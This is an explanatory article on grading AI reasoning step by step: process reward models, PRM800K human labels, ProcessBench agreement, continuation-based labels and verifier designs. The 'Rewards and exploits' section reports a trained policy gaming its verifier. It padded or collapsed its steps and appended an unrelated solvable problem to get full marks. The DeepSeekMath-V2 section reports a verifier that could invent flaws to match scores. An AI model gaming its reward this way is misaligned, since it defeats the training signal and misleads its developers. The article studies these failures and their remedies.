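# Who decides what counts as a verified step when AI reasoning is graded piece by piece

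## What grading reasoning step by step involves

A language model usually writes out its reasoning before it answers a hard question. Step-by-step grading means judging that reasoning one step at a time. A step may be a line of a solution, a search query or a single factual claim. Developers use the grades to pick the best of several finished answers, or to train the model to produce more of what was graded well. The model being trained is called the policy, and the person or software that grades the steps is called the verifier.

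An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, while a process reward depends on the steps. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, ran the first comprehensive comparison of the two at the AI company DeepMind, using grade-school word problems. They were partly interested in teaching, where a bad argument that ends in the right number is much harder to catch than a wrong answer, which anyone with an answer key can reject. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, treats the claim that an answer is right and the claim that the reasoning is sound as needing separate evidence. Process rewards address the soundness of the reasoning, but they require many more judgements because an answer key covers only the last line of a solution.

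### One solution, several fair gradings

Take this question. Ana and Ben each buy one 8-euro flag for every country that founded NATO. Ana also buys a 2-euro pin, and Ben a 9-euro poster. How much more does Ben spend than Ana? A model answers:

1. NATO had 12 founding members.
2. Twelve is an even number.
3. Twelve flags at 8 euros cost 12 × 8 = 86 euros.
4. Ana spends 86 + 2 = 88 euros and Ben spends 86 + 9 = 95 euros.
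5. Ben spends 95 − 88 = 7 euros more.

Seven is right. The flags really cost 96 euros, but both people pay for the same flags, so the mistake drops out in the subtraction. An outcome reward gives this solution full marks. The steps are another matter:

| Step | True? | Follows from what came before? | Backed by a source? | Useful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No, the question does not give the number | No | Yes, on this route |
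| 2 | Yes | Yes | Needs none | No |
| 3 | No | No | Needs none | Arguable, since the figure drops out |
| 4 | No, the real totals are 98 and 105 | Yes | Needs none | Yes, on this route |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Needs none | Yes |

Reasonable graders could disagree about these steps. An arithmetic teacher would probably flag step 3 and accept step 1. A fact-checker would stop at step 1 and ask where the number came from. A mathematician might strike out the first four steps as unnecessary, since 9 − 2 is enough to answer the question.

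### The decisions behind a verdict

Before a verdict on a step means anything, somebody has to decide where the step begins and ends, what standard it has to meet, what evidence the verifier may consult, what to do when there is no evidence, and how to combine the verdicts on single steps into a score for the reasoning as a whole.

Where the boundaries between steps fall affects the grade. If steps are judged on whether they are true, two of the five steps above are wrong. Splitting step 4 into its two sums would make that three of six, while merging it with step 3 would make it one of four. *TRACES* (2026) reviews ways to divide a model's output and reports no consensus on what a reasoning step is. Many systems divide it at line breaks. *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (2026) points out that this can break one long sentence into fragments or lump several steps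 together, and has a language model place the boundaries instead. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) reports that a valid partial step can lose marks just because of a badly placed break, particularly in computer code.

Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, sort the criteria used to grade a step into four types. A step is grounded if it is true to the question and to any documents supplied with it, and valid if it contains no error and follows logically. Its utility is how much it contributes to reaching the right answer. It is coherent if earlier steps lead up to it. If the model had skipped step 3 and stated that Ana spends 98 euros, the claim would have been valid, since a reader could work it out, but incoherent. How much a solution may leave out is partly a matter of taste. Lee and Hockenmaier cite the sentence "A part of something is present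 in that something", which one dataset marks as a necessary step and another as unnecessary.

Graders also differ on how to treat steps that are true but useless, like step 2. The labelling instructions in *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) tell the grader to check whether each step is redundant and whether its idea is close to the best approach, but the judge model in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) counts accurate restatements and conversational filler as correct. Only the first set of verdicts would encourage a policy trained on it to be terse.

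Studies also differ in what annotators may use as evidence. Uesato and colleagues showed their annotators a full reference solution. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), a study from OpenAI, gave its annotators only the final answer, to avoid steering them towards one route. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test set for reasoning about sound recordings, has a stricter rule that annotators must be able to justify each label from the recording, the question and the step alone. The worry is that a grader who knows the answer to the flag example is 7, and sees the solution reach it, may overlook the 86.

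When a step cites no source, as with Step 1, a verifier could reject it, set it aside as unverifiable, or pass it from memory. *FaithMed* (2026), a training method for medical reasoning, instead makes the criteria depend on the situation, judging how well a step uses evidence only after a search has returned some. This is fair to steps that need no source, but lenient toward steps that needed one when no search was made.

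The verdicts on individual steps then have to be combined into one score for the whole solution. Suppose a learned verifier gives five steps probabilities of being correct of 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. *VersaPRM* (2025) lists three ways to combine such scores, which are to take the minimum (here 0.2), the last (0.9) or the average (0.7). Lightman and colleagues multiplied them (about 0.09). The same solution can therefore score anywhere from about 0.09 to 0.9, depending on the method. Multiplication also slightly penalizes long solutions, since five steps at 0.95 each come to 0.77 and ten come to 0.60.

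In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that a chain of reasoning should get a score close to that of its worst step, because the chain is correct only if every step is. They object that averaging gives all steps equal credit, regardless of which one caused the failure. Their formula can be adjusted from counting only the worst step to taking a plain average.

### Two meanings of a step score

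A score of 0.9 on a step can stand for either of two things: a 90% chance that the step is correct, or a 90% chance that the solution, having got this far, will end in the right answer. Uesato and colleagues trained models of both sorts. One learned from human labels that recorded whether the steps so far were correct. The other learned from labels that gave every step the verdict on the final answer, so its score at each step estimated the chance of eventual success. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) writes that chance as

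q_t = Pr(final answer is correct | x, s_≤t)

where x is the problem and s_≤t stands for the steps up to number t. As Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, remark in a footnote, the literature uses the name process reward model (PRM), meaning a learned verifier that scores steps, for both.

Step 3 of the flag problem gets nearly opposite scores under the two meanings. The step is false, so its correctness is close to 0, but the chance of a right final answer is still high because the cost of the flags is in both totals and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The scores are reversed when a student makes a correct substitution in an integral but it leads nowhere. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also warns that step labels record whether a step is correct, not necessarily whether the model is on the right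 path.

There is a case for scoring either a step's correctness or the chance of success after it. Estimating the chance of success is cheap because it requires only an answer key, not people to read the steps, and it is arguably the right measure for deciding which half-finished solution to continue. But that chance depends on which model continues the solution, since a strong model may recover from an error that a weak one would not. Jia and colleagues add that such a score reflects what comes after a step, which makes the actual error hard to find. The choice also affects how to combine the scores. The lowest score matters most if they measure correctness, but if they measure the chance of success, the last one already takes the whole solution into account.

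In practice, grading instructions combine the meanings. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to mark the first "major mistake", which they defined as a step that either states something incorrect or must be undone to reach the correct solution. Step 3 meets the first criterion but not the second.

### After the first error

The arithmetic in step 4 is right but its totals are wrong, so it is unclear how a grader should mark it. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* describes a similar case in logic. A model simplifying a true-or-false expression drops a pair of brackets, so that a "not" that applied to the whole expression now applies only to its first part. Several later simplifications are valid for this changed expression, but not for the one in the question. Judging such steps locally gives a different result from judging them by their contribution to the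 answer. The paper discards everything after the first mistake. Lightman and colleagues also stopped at the first mistake, partly to keep labelling costs down.

Jia and colleagues avoid the problem by labelling the solution so far instead of the single step. Once it contains an error, every longer version contains it too, so steps 4 and 5 both count as wrong. They state this rule for reasoning that never corrects itself, but recent models often do. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) gives two rules for reasoning that does. A step that builds on a mistake is wrong (error propagation), and a step that repairs the mistake, or starts afresh without one, is correct (error cessation). Under the second rule, the model's last step would have been marked correct if it had written "the flags cost them both the same, so the difference is 9 − 2 = 7".

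*AudioProcessBench* words the test differently, so that a later step inherits an error only if it adopts the error as a load-bearing premise. Whether the 86 is such a premise in step 5 is debatable, because the step subtracts two totals that contain it, but the difference would be 7 whatever the flags cost. The sentence that gives the right answer may therefore count as correct, incorrect or ungraded, depending on which set of carefully written rules is used.

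### How a verdict becomes training

In a widely used training method, the policy answers the same question several times, the verifier scores each answer, and the training program compares each score with the rest of the group. The method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and it comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its central formula is

A_i = (r_i − mean) / std

Here r_i is the score of answer i, and mean and std are the average and standard deviation of the group's scores. The result, A_i, is the advantage. The update makes that answer more likely if A_i is positive and less likely if it is negative. The size of A_i determines how strong the update is.

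Suppose the policy gives four answers, two right and two wrong, and the verifier marks all four correctly. The mean score and the standard deviation are both 0.5. If the verifier passes one of the wrong answers by mistake, the mean rises to 0.75 and the standard deviation falls to about 0.43.

| Answer | Proper score | Advantage | Score after one flip | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 1 | +1 | 1 | +0.58 |
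| B (right) | 1 | +1 | 1 | +0.58 |
| C (wrong) | 0 | −1 | 1 | +0.58 |
| D (wrong) | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1.73 |

Training now encourages answer C when it should discourage it. The same error gives A and B less credit than they should get and D a heavier penalty, even though the verifier marked all three accurately.

If all four scores are the same, each equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove a more general result for right-or-wrong scores in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*: the standard deviation scales the update, so the update is largest when the group is evenly split. A single bad verdict can therefore matter more on hard questions. If only one answer in four is right and the verifier rejects it, the model learns nothing from the group. If all four are wrong and the verifier accepts one,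 that answer gets an advantage of +1.73, more than a right answer gets in an evenly split group.

*DeepSeekMath* also describes a version that gives a reward at the end of each step. The program normalises the step scores across the group, and each word of an answer then receives the sum of the scores for its own step and all later ones. A wrong verdict on step 4 therefore changes the training signal for steps 1 to 3 as well. The sum also depends on the number of steps, so where the steps are divided directly affects the training signal.

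Passing a wrong answer or step is a false positive, and rejecting a correct one is a false negative. Applying either term requires first deciding what the reward is for. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that passing a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive if the designer wanted valid reasoning, but not an error if the designer wanted right answers. The flag solution is such a case. Gupta and Joshi also distinguish random errors from systematic ones, which depend on some feature of the answer that a policy can learn to produce or avoid.

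Four main kinds of verifier judge reasoning: people, learned models, document lookups, and programs such as proof checkers. The last three can run without anyone reading each answer, but people still shape the criteria. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) trace where those criteria come from in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*. With an answer key, people influence grading through the target answer attached to each question. Developers can also train a model on past human judgements and reuse it to grade new work. Even a program's acceptance of a formal proof may rest on references and rules that people wrote.

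## Human graders: the PRM800K labels

The best-known collection of human step grades is PRM800K, which OpenAI released in 2023 alongside *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Lightman and colleagues had a version of GPT-4 write solutions to problems from MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, and hired people to grade the solutions line by line. The labellers produced 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. About 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions remain after excluding quality-control items and steps that labellers could not complete.

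The graders had to be able to follow the mathematics. In *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, a talk to OpenAI's forum, Lightman (2023) recalled that the company ended up recruiting PhD students in mathematics and physics, who wanted work like a teaching assistant's for slightly better pay. Harder problems would need rarer and more expensive graders.

### Three grades

Human graders gave each step one of three grades. A step is neutral if it is appropriate in context, reasonable and correct, and contains only computations that a reader can easily verify. It is positive if it meets those conditions and makes progress towards the solution. Every other step is negative.

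A negative step may therefore be true but out of place, unreasonable or hard to check. Whether a step is correct is a mathematical question, but the labeller has to judge whether it is appropriate, reasonable and easy to verify, and whether it makes progress. The full instructions, which OpenAI published with the data, define some of these terms more precisely. Checking a step should take no more than about 30 seconds. The labeller may use a calculator or look up a theorem, but a step that calls for pencil and paper is bad. The time needed depends on the labeller, and the instructions allow more to anyone who is rusty in the area.

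Progress is harder to judge. Suppose a model asked for the last digit of 2^10000 starts listing powers of 2. The first few lines are positive because they help reveal a pattern. If the list goes on too long, it no longer makes progress, so the labeller should switch to neutral somewhere between 2^6 and 2^10. Under the instructions, labellers also "don't have to be 100% systematic about these gray areas."

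A sample record from the dataset shows how much is left to the labeller's judgement. The problem asks for the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. The model first restates the question, then proposes factoring both numbers into primes and looking for common factors, then gets the factorisation of 200,000 wrong. The labeller marked these steps neutral, neutral and negative. The second grade is debatable, since the reference solution uses the method that the step proposes. A labeller could call the step neutral if the method seemed too obvious to mention, or positive if choosing a method seemed like progress.

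Lightman and colleagues also describe the neutral grade in two ways. The definition above comes from their account of the labelling instructions. In the main text, they describe neutral as a mark of ambiguity, for steps that are subtly misleading, or technically valid but poor suggestions. It is hard to see how a misleading step could also be reasonable, as the labellers' definition requires. The instructions are the better guide for anyone reusing the labels, because the labellers worked from them.

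### What the labellers saw

The labellers saw the correct final answer but no worked solution. Lightman and colleagues thought the answer could sometimes help labellers clear up their own misunderstandings. The answer also shows whether there is a mistake to look for.

Collection ran in two phases. In phase 1, which produced about 5% of the data, labellers graded several alternatives for each next step. If they rated every alternative negative, they could write their own. The solution then continued from a randomly chosen positive step, or from a neutral one if none was positive. This often led to long runs of neutral steps that were sensible but hardly advanced the solution, and labellers spent much of their time on them.

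In phase 2 the model wrote whole solutions in advance, and grading stopped at the first negative step. OpenAI picked the wrong-answer solutions that its best process reward model so far scored highest, rather than a typical mix. It did this over ten rounds, retraining the reward model between them. Each solution picked this way contained at least one mistake that the reward model had missed, so labelling it should improve the model more. In a later simulation with smaller models, Lightman and colleagues estimated that labels on solutions selected in this way were about 2.6 times as useful as labels on solutions chosen at random.

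In phase 1, 85.1% of solutions reached the correct answer, but in phase 2 only 13.2% did. A phase 2 labeller who compared the last line with the answer key therefore usually knew that the solution contained an error. Knowing this probably helped labellers catch subtle mistakes, but it may also have made a clumsy but sound step look like the error.

The steps after the first error in a flawed solution also have no grade. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025), which tested models on PRM800K, reports that the median solution has 12 steps and the median first error is at step 5, so the last seven steps are typically ungraded.

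### Screening and disagreement

Before phase 2, every labeller labelled 30 screening problems. The researchers had already marked which steps it was reasonable to call incorrect, and they admitted only labellers who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. In each later round, they mixed 10 to 20 more of these problems into the ordinary work. They removed labellers whose quality fell too low and wrote teaching material about common mistakes.

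The OpenAI researchers' own grades were the standard for judging labellers under this system. Lightman and colleagues describe no procedure for resolving disagreements between two labellers over an ordinary solution, and they report no rate of agreement among labellers. The checks focused on whether labellers caught bad steps, so they did little to define the line between neutral and positive ones.

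Uesato and colleagues had compared their annotators with one another by having 20% of their solutions labelled twice. They dropped the work of annotators who often disagreed with others, along with problems that annotators had flagged as ambiguous. This removed about a fifth of their data and left 9,856 step labels, roughly one for every 80 in PRM800K.

### From grades to a score

OpenAI trained its reward model to predict the probability of each grade at each step. To rank whole solutions, the researchers had to decide whether to count a neutral step as good or bad, and how to combine the step scores. They tried two options for each. The table gives the share of 500 test problems for which the top-ranked of 1,860 solutions had the right answer.

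| | Multiply the step scores | Take the lowest step score |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral counts as positive | 78.2% | 77.6% |
| Neutral counts as negative | 77.4% | 77.8% |

The best and worst results differ by four problems. Lightman and colleagues chose to multiply the scores and count neutral as positive. *FreePRM* (2025), which proposes a way to train step graders without step labels, objects that this makes no meaningful use of the neutral grade, because it ends up as one of the other two. That is a fair criticism of the scoring, because once neutral counts as positive, the labeller's view of whether a step made progress no longer affects the result. It also means that the doubtful grade on the prime-factor step does no harm. The distinction between neutral and negative matters far more, and it depends on words like "reasonable" and "easily".

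Multiplying the step scores is meant to give the probability that every step is correct. If each step scores 0.9, a ten-step solution gets 0.9^10, or about 0.35, and a twenty-step solution gets about 0.12. Taking the lowest score instead gives 0.9 for both.

Whether the longer solution deserves its lower score depends on why it is longer. If it makes twenty separate risky moves, it has more chances to go wrong, which the minimum doesn't reflect. If it makes the same ten moves but spreads each over two lines, the lower score is unfair unless the reward model scores the smaller steps higher. They would need about 0.95 each to bring the total back to 0.35.

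### The comparison with outcome rewards

The 78.2% figure was also the paper's main result. Lightman and colleagues report that, on the same 500 problems, an outcome reward model trained only on whether final answers were right scored 72.4%, and taking the most common answer among the solutions scored 69.6%. The process model's lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from.

The outcome model's training set was about ten times larger than the process model's and came from ordinary sampling, while the process model's contained many convincing mistakes. To control for these differences, the researchers trained small models on identical sets of solutions, using the large process model in place of human labellers. Training on step grades still gave better results at every dataset size. Part of the advantage came from solutions that, like the flag example, reach the right answer by bad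 reasoning. When the large model was used to judge whether whole solutions were sound, the outcome model improved noticeably but still did worse than the process model.

Uesato and colleagues found little difference in final-answer errors between step grading and outcome grading on grade-school problems. Lightman and colleagues attributed this to scale. In their own results, a small amount of step grading performs about as well as a large amount of outcome grading, and outperforms it as the number of step grades grows.

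These experiments measure success by the final answer, so they are good evidence that step grades help a verifier find right answers, but they do not establish how often the grades are right. The reward model passed some bad steps. In one problem, Alice and Bob have identical bags of five differently coloured balls. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back. To find the probability that the bags end up with the same contents, one solution counted five ways this could happen, one per colour. There are ten, because Bob has two balls of the colour Alice moved. The reward model accepted the step and the final answer of 1/6, but the right answer is 1/3.

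### How many of the labels are wrong?

*DeepSeekMath* states that about 20% of the annotations in PRM800K are incorrect, as an example of how unreliable a training signal can be even after careful work by trained people. It does not explain how anyone measured this or what counted as incorrect. Its only reference is to a comment in a discussion thread about the dataset. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / openai/prm800k issues and pull requests*, an index of such threads, lists the thread as "Question about the correctness of step-level rating".

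The figure is hard to use without knowing what it is a percentage of. PRM800K has about 11 labels per solution. If one label in five were wrong, at random, fewer than one solution in ten would have only correct labels. But only about 2% of labels would be wrong if one solution in five had a single wrong label. The type of error also matters, since mistaking a positive step for a neutral one doesn't change the score under the method OpenAI chose.

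The 75% pass mark shows how much disagreement OpenAI would tolerate in a new labeller, but it does not measure the error rate. The 20% is best read as a rough estimate of unknown origin.

### ProcessBench

A later test set, *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), gives a much better idea of how much expert graders agree. It contains 3,400 solutions by twelve language models to problems ranging from grade-school to olympiad level. The task is to find the earliest error in a solution or conclude that there is none. Errors include wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misused concepts and missing justifications, but the annotators were free to rely on their own expertise.

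The other dataset has no neutral grade, and a step that is true but useless passes. A true step that takes pencil and paper to check may also pass, though OpenAI's instructions for PRM800K would make it negative. The two datasets therefore use different standards for what looks like the same judgement.

Zheng and colleagues' annotators had doctoral-level mathematical expertise and had passed an examination, but they hesitated over solutions when they were unsure of the right approach. The researchers therefore gave them reference solutions, which OpenAI had withheld from its annotators, and still told them to check every step.

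Three experts graded each solution. If they disagreed, more joined, up to five in total, until three gave the same verdict. The researchers discarded solutions on which no three agreed. They also discarded the cases, under 1%, in which the experts found no error but the final answer was wrong. In all, they discarded about 30% of the solutions. The table covers only the rest. Its last column gives the share of solutions with a correct final answer in which the experts found an error.

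| Problem set | First three agreed, sound solutions | First three agreed, flawed solutions | Right answer, flawed step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 95.9% | 66.7% | 3.5% |
| MATH | 91.9% | 59.4% | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 85.0% | 52.8% | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 80.1% | 47.8% | 51.8% |

Some of the extra disagreement over flawed solutions is expected, because there is only one way to mark a solution as error-free but many steps where an expert could mark an error. But agreement falls with difficulty in both columns. Including discarded solutions, the first three experts were unanimous on slightly under half of the solutions they graded.

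Discarding disputed cases makes the test cleaner, but a verifier with a high score has then matched experts only where they agree. When that verifier is used to train a policy, it also grades disputed cases.

A model that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K beat the existing open process reward models, including Math-Shepherd, whose labels come from final answers instead of people. *SPRM* (2026), a paper from November, still uses that model as a baseline. On Omni-MATH, the PRM800K model accepts 87.2% of the error-free solutions but locates the first error in only 27.1% of the flawed ones. The labels may partly explain the missed errors, but so may the model's modest size or the shift from MATH problems to olympiad problems.

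Human step labels remain useful for this task. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also tests its verifier on ProcessBench, counting the first step that scores below 0.5 as the error. In its tests, the strongest model had additional large-scale step supervision, and a model trained on automatically generated labels did very badly.

### The three grades as a prompt

OpenAI's three grades are still in use, sometimes without human labellers. One verifier prompt from 2026 has a language model act as a strict auditor and mark each step +1, 0 or −1. A step gets 0 if it is correct but trivial or does not advance the solution, which is close to what neutral meant to OpenAI's labellers. Anything ambiguous or impossible to verify gets −1, whereas the main text of the 2023 paper reserved the neutral grade for ambiguous steps. Later steps that depend on a wrong one also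 get −1, so grading no longer has to stop at the first error.

The scoring formula accompanying the prompt gives a neutral step half credit. A ten-step solution with six positive and four neutral steps has a step score of 0.8. The score would be 1 if neutral steps counted as positive and 0.6 if they counted as negative.

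## Labels computed from final answers and model votes

Human step grades are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers have looked for ways to compute them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, introduced a method that many later teams adopted. It needs only a set of problems with known answers. To label a step, a model called the completer takes the solution up to that point and finishes it N times, and a program counts how many of the N final answers match the answer key. The step then gets one of two labels:

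soft label = (continuations that reach the right answer) / N

hard label = 1 if at least one continuation reaches it, otherwise 0

### A wrong step with six recoveries

Step 3 of the flag problem gives the cost of twelve 8-euro flags as 86 euros instead of 96. Suppose the completer writes eight continuations from this step. Four correct the error, two carry the 86 into both totals, where it cancels, and two go wrong somewhere else. Six of the eight reach the right answer, so the soft label is 0.75 and the hard label is 1. Either label trains a verifier to rate this incorrect step as good.

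This is not a mistake by the method's own standard, because Wang and colleagues define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. Jia and colleagues call a step erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before. Under Wang's definition, truth and logic matter only as far as they affect the completer's chances of reaching the correct answer. People using the method don't have to decide what a valid step is, but they still choose the answer key, the completer, the number of continuations and the type of label.

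When Wang and colleagues labelled 160 steps of grade-school solutions by hand, the hard labels agreed with theirs 86% of the time with four continuations, but less often as the number rose. They suspected false positives, which become more likely with more continuations. If a completer recovers from a certain wrong step one time in ten, the chance that at least one continuation recovers, so that the step is labelled correct, is 34% with four continuations, 57% with eight and over 99% with 64.

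Soft labels are noisy when there are few continuations and improve with more. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* criticizes the usual training method for treating the observed share of successes as the true chance of success. If the true chance is 75%, eight continuations produce exactly six successes less than a third of the time.

The labels were still useful. In the 2023 experiments, a verifier trained on them picked right answers to MATH problems more often than one trained on PRM800K. Wang and colleagues attributed this to their dataset, which was four times as large and built from solutions more like the ones being ranked. Using the verifier's step scores as a reward also raised one small model's accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% using an outcome reward model.

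### Weak and strong completers

*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used four completers to compare labels of this kind with the expert labels in ProcessBench. The labels placed the first error too early on problems that a completer could rarely solve, because it often failed even when the steps so far were correct. They placed the error too late when the completer was capable, because it tended to repair the first mistake and fail only after several more. Switching to a stronger completer therefore partly replaces false negatives with false positives.

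As one remedy, Ding and colleagues divide a step's success rate by the completer's success rate on the whole problem, capping the result at 1. If a model solves the problem 50% of the time from scratch and 40% of the time from a given step, the step gets 0.8. This makes labels from weak and strong completers easier to compare. But the division can only raise a score, so it doesn't correct for repaired mistakes. To address those, they also use soft labels instead of hard ones for the steps just before the apparent error.

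*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) uses a language model to detect repairs in successful continuations. If a continuation reached the correct answer by explicitly correcting the step, it counts as a failure for that step. In the flag example, the four continuations that recomputed the cost would count as failures, lowering the soft label to 0.25. The two in which the 86 cancels would still count as successes, so the hard label would still be 1.

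### The Qwen team's comparison

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), of Alibaba's Qwen team, compared these labels with two alternatives in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They trained small verifiers on labels from continuations, on a larger language model's verdicts on each step, and on PRM800K. They then tested how well each verifier found the first error in ProcessBench solutions and how well it picked the best of eight solutions, judged by the final answer. The ProcessBench score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of flawed solutions in which the verifier finds the first error and the share of sound solutions that it passes.

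| Source of the labels | Training samples | Finding errors (F1) | Picking answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Continuations, Qwen's own data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Verdicts of a larger model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human labels, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels gave the best error detection and used the least data. For picking answers, the order of the last three rows is reversed, but the differences are small, and no verifier beat taking the most common of the eight answers (66.2%).

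The two tests measure different things. A test that scores only the final answer doesn't penalize a verifier for accepting bad reasoning that leads to a right answer. On ProcessBench solutions with a right answer but a flawed step, the verifier trained on Math-Shepherd's data found the error in 3.8% of cases on average, compared with 38.2% for the one trained on PRM800K. Several public process reward models had also largely become outcome graders. Zhang and colleagues found that these models gave their lowest score to the last step, which contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions.

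The comparison favours human labels in one respect, since people also decided the correct verdicts in ProcessBench. But that can hardly explain all of the difference. On Omni-MATH's olympiad-level problems, the verifier trained on Qwen's continuation labels rejected nearly half of the sound solutions and found the first error in only 12% of the flawed ones.

Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions for which the continuations and the larger model agreed on where the first error was, which left about 40% of the data. A verifier trained on this data was far better at finding errors than one trained on all the continuation labels, and about as good as one trained on all the larger model's verdicts. The researchers filtered the data because continuation labels depend heavily on the completer and so need to be checked against a judgment of the step itself.

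This filter would probably remove the flag solution, because the continuations would pass every step while the larger model would reject the step with the 86. The 7-billion-parameter verifier that the team released was trained on filtered data, yet it caught 53.9% of bad steps in solutions with right answers, more than the verifier trained on PRM800K. That may seem surprising, since the filter can remove examples of such steps from the training data.

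They also tested stricter thresholds for calling a step correct, from more than one successful continuation in eight up to nearly all. Performance fell as the threshold rose, and the most lenient rule, which marks a step wrong only if all eight continuations fail, worked best. A likely reason is that sound steps in hard problems often have few successful continuations, so a strict rule marks too many of them wrong.

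### ScalePRM's sixteen verdicts

Continuation labels need an answer key, but *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) labeled steps without one. One model wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 mathematics problems, and a second model, Qwen3-32B, checked every solution 16 times. Each check gave a verdict on every step, and the majority verdict became that step's label. *ScalePRM* then used one written check that matched the majority on all steps as a training example for a new verifier.

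The researchers set the standard in their instructions to the checking model. It had to mark every step correct or incorrect, with no partial credit, and an omission was enough to make a step incorrect. This left the model to judge how much a solution may leave out, which human graders dispute, and the vote recorded its most common judgment.

The resulting verifier scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 63.9 for one trained on single checks and 66.4 for one trained on checks made with the reference answer in view. Rahman and colleagues explain that seeing the answer hurts because it anchors the checker, which then passes flawed steps when the solution's final answer is correct and rejects sound steps when it is wrong.

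The lead over the reference-answer method was only 1.1 points, though it grew to 2.5 for verifiers that wrote out their reasons. As a more direct check, Rahman and colleagues labelled 788 steps from 75 solutions themselves, without looking at the computed labels. The majority vote matched their labels on 89% of steps, and a single check matched on 76%. This is good evidence that voting beats one verdict, but it does not test the explanation about anchoring, because neither set of labels came from a checker that had seen the answer.

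### Rewards and exploits

Rahman and colleagues next used their verifier as the reward for training a 7-billion-parameter policy. The policy averaged 47.4% across six mathematics benchmarks, against 43.9% for one trained with an answer key. The gain was only one problem on each of the two smallest benchmarks, which have 30 problems each, but the policy still led on all six when the researchers averaged over 16 attempts per problem. Its reward was the verifier's final yes or no, given after the verifier had explained its verdict on each step. A policy trained with a verifier that gave step verdicts without explanations averaged only 44.1%.

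They also tried rewards that counted the steps directly. One was

r = 0.4 × k/n + 0.6 × y

where n is the number of steps, k is the number that the verifier marks correct, and y is 1 if it accepts the solution and 0 if not. Consider a wrong solution with three of five steps correct. Its reward is 0.4 × 3/5 = 0.24. Now let the policy split the same work into 20 steps, so that 18 are correct and the same two mistakes remain. The reward rises to 0.4 × 18/20 = 0.36, and the answer is still wrong.

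The difference can matter even though it is small next to the 1.0 that a fully correct solution earns, because GRPO rescales rewards within each group of answers. If a policy generates four wrong solutions, and three score 0.24 while the padded one scores 0.36, the padded one gets an advantage of +1.73. A single correct solution in a group of four would get the same advantage if the answers were graded with an answer key.

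The policy did learn to pad. In one example, a solution that took 19 steps early in training took 39 later, with simple additions spread over several lines. Padding also appeared under a second reward, which used the verdicts to avoid rewarding bad steps in accepted solutions or penalizing good steps in rejected ones. As solutions got longer, the verifier marked few of their steps incorrect.

A third reward divided each step's credit by the number of steps, so the policy put the whole solution in a single step, which could then earn full credit. Because the policy controls where its steps begin and end, it can change any reward that depends on the step count without changing its mathematics.

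The most damaging exploit, which did not rely on step counts, arose when the researchers set no format rules. The policy attempted the problem and then appended an unrelated one that it could already solve. The verifier graded the appended problem and gave full marks, so training reward reached its maximum while test accuracy fell to nearly zero. Rahman and colleagues stopped this by requiring exactly one marked answer with nothing after it.

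### Checking the verifier's complaints

A verifier can also give the right score for a bad reason. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in training a model to grade written proofs. Mathematicians scored proofs at 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if they were fatally flawed. The verifier wrote a list of problems and a score, and its reward depended on how close its score was to the mathematicians'. It could therefore earn full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing the flaws.

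The remedy was a second model, a meta-verifier, that reads the proof and the verifier's complaints and judges whether the problems exist and justify the score. Mathematicians graded a sample of complaints to train it. The verifier's reward became a product:

reward = format × closeness of the score × quality of the complaints

If a proof deserves 0 and the verifier gives it 0 because of an imaginary gap, closeness is 1 but quality is 0, so the reward is 0. With this change, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier produced both those quality ratings and the training reward, so the ratings are weaker evidence than new human ratings would be.

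Shao and colleagues later used both models to label new proofs automatically. The verifier analyses each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks each reported problem several times, with a majority vote deciding whether the problem is real. If enough of the analyses that give the lowest score are confirmed, the proof gets that score. If no analysis finds a confirmed problem, the proof gets 1. The remaining proofs are sent to experts or discarded. This procedure entirely replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and the team reports that in spot checks the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

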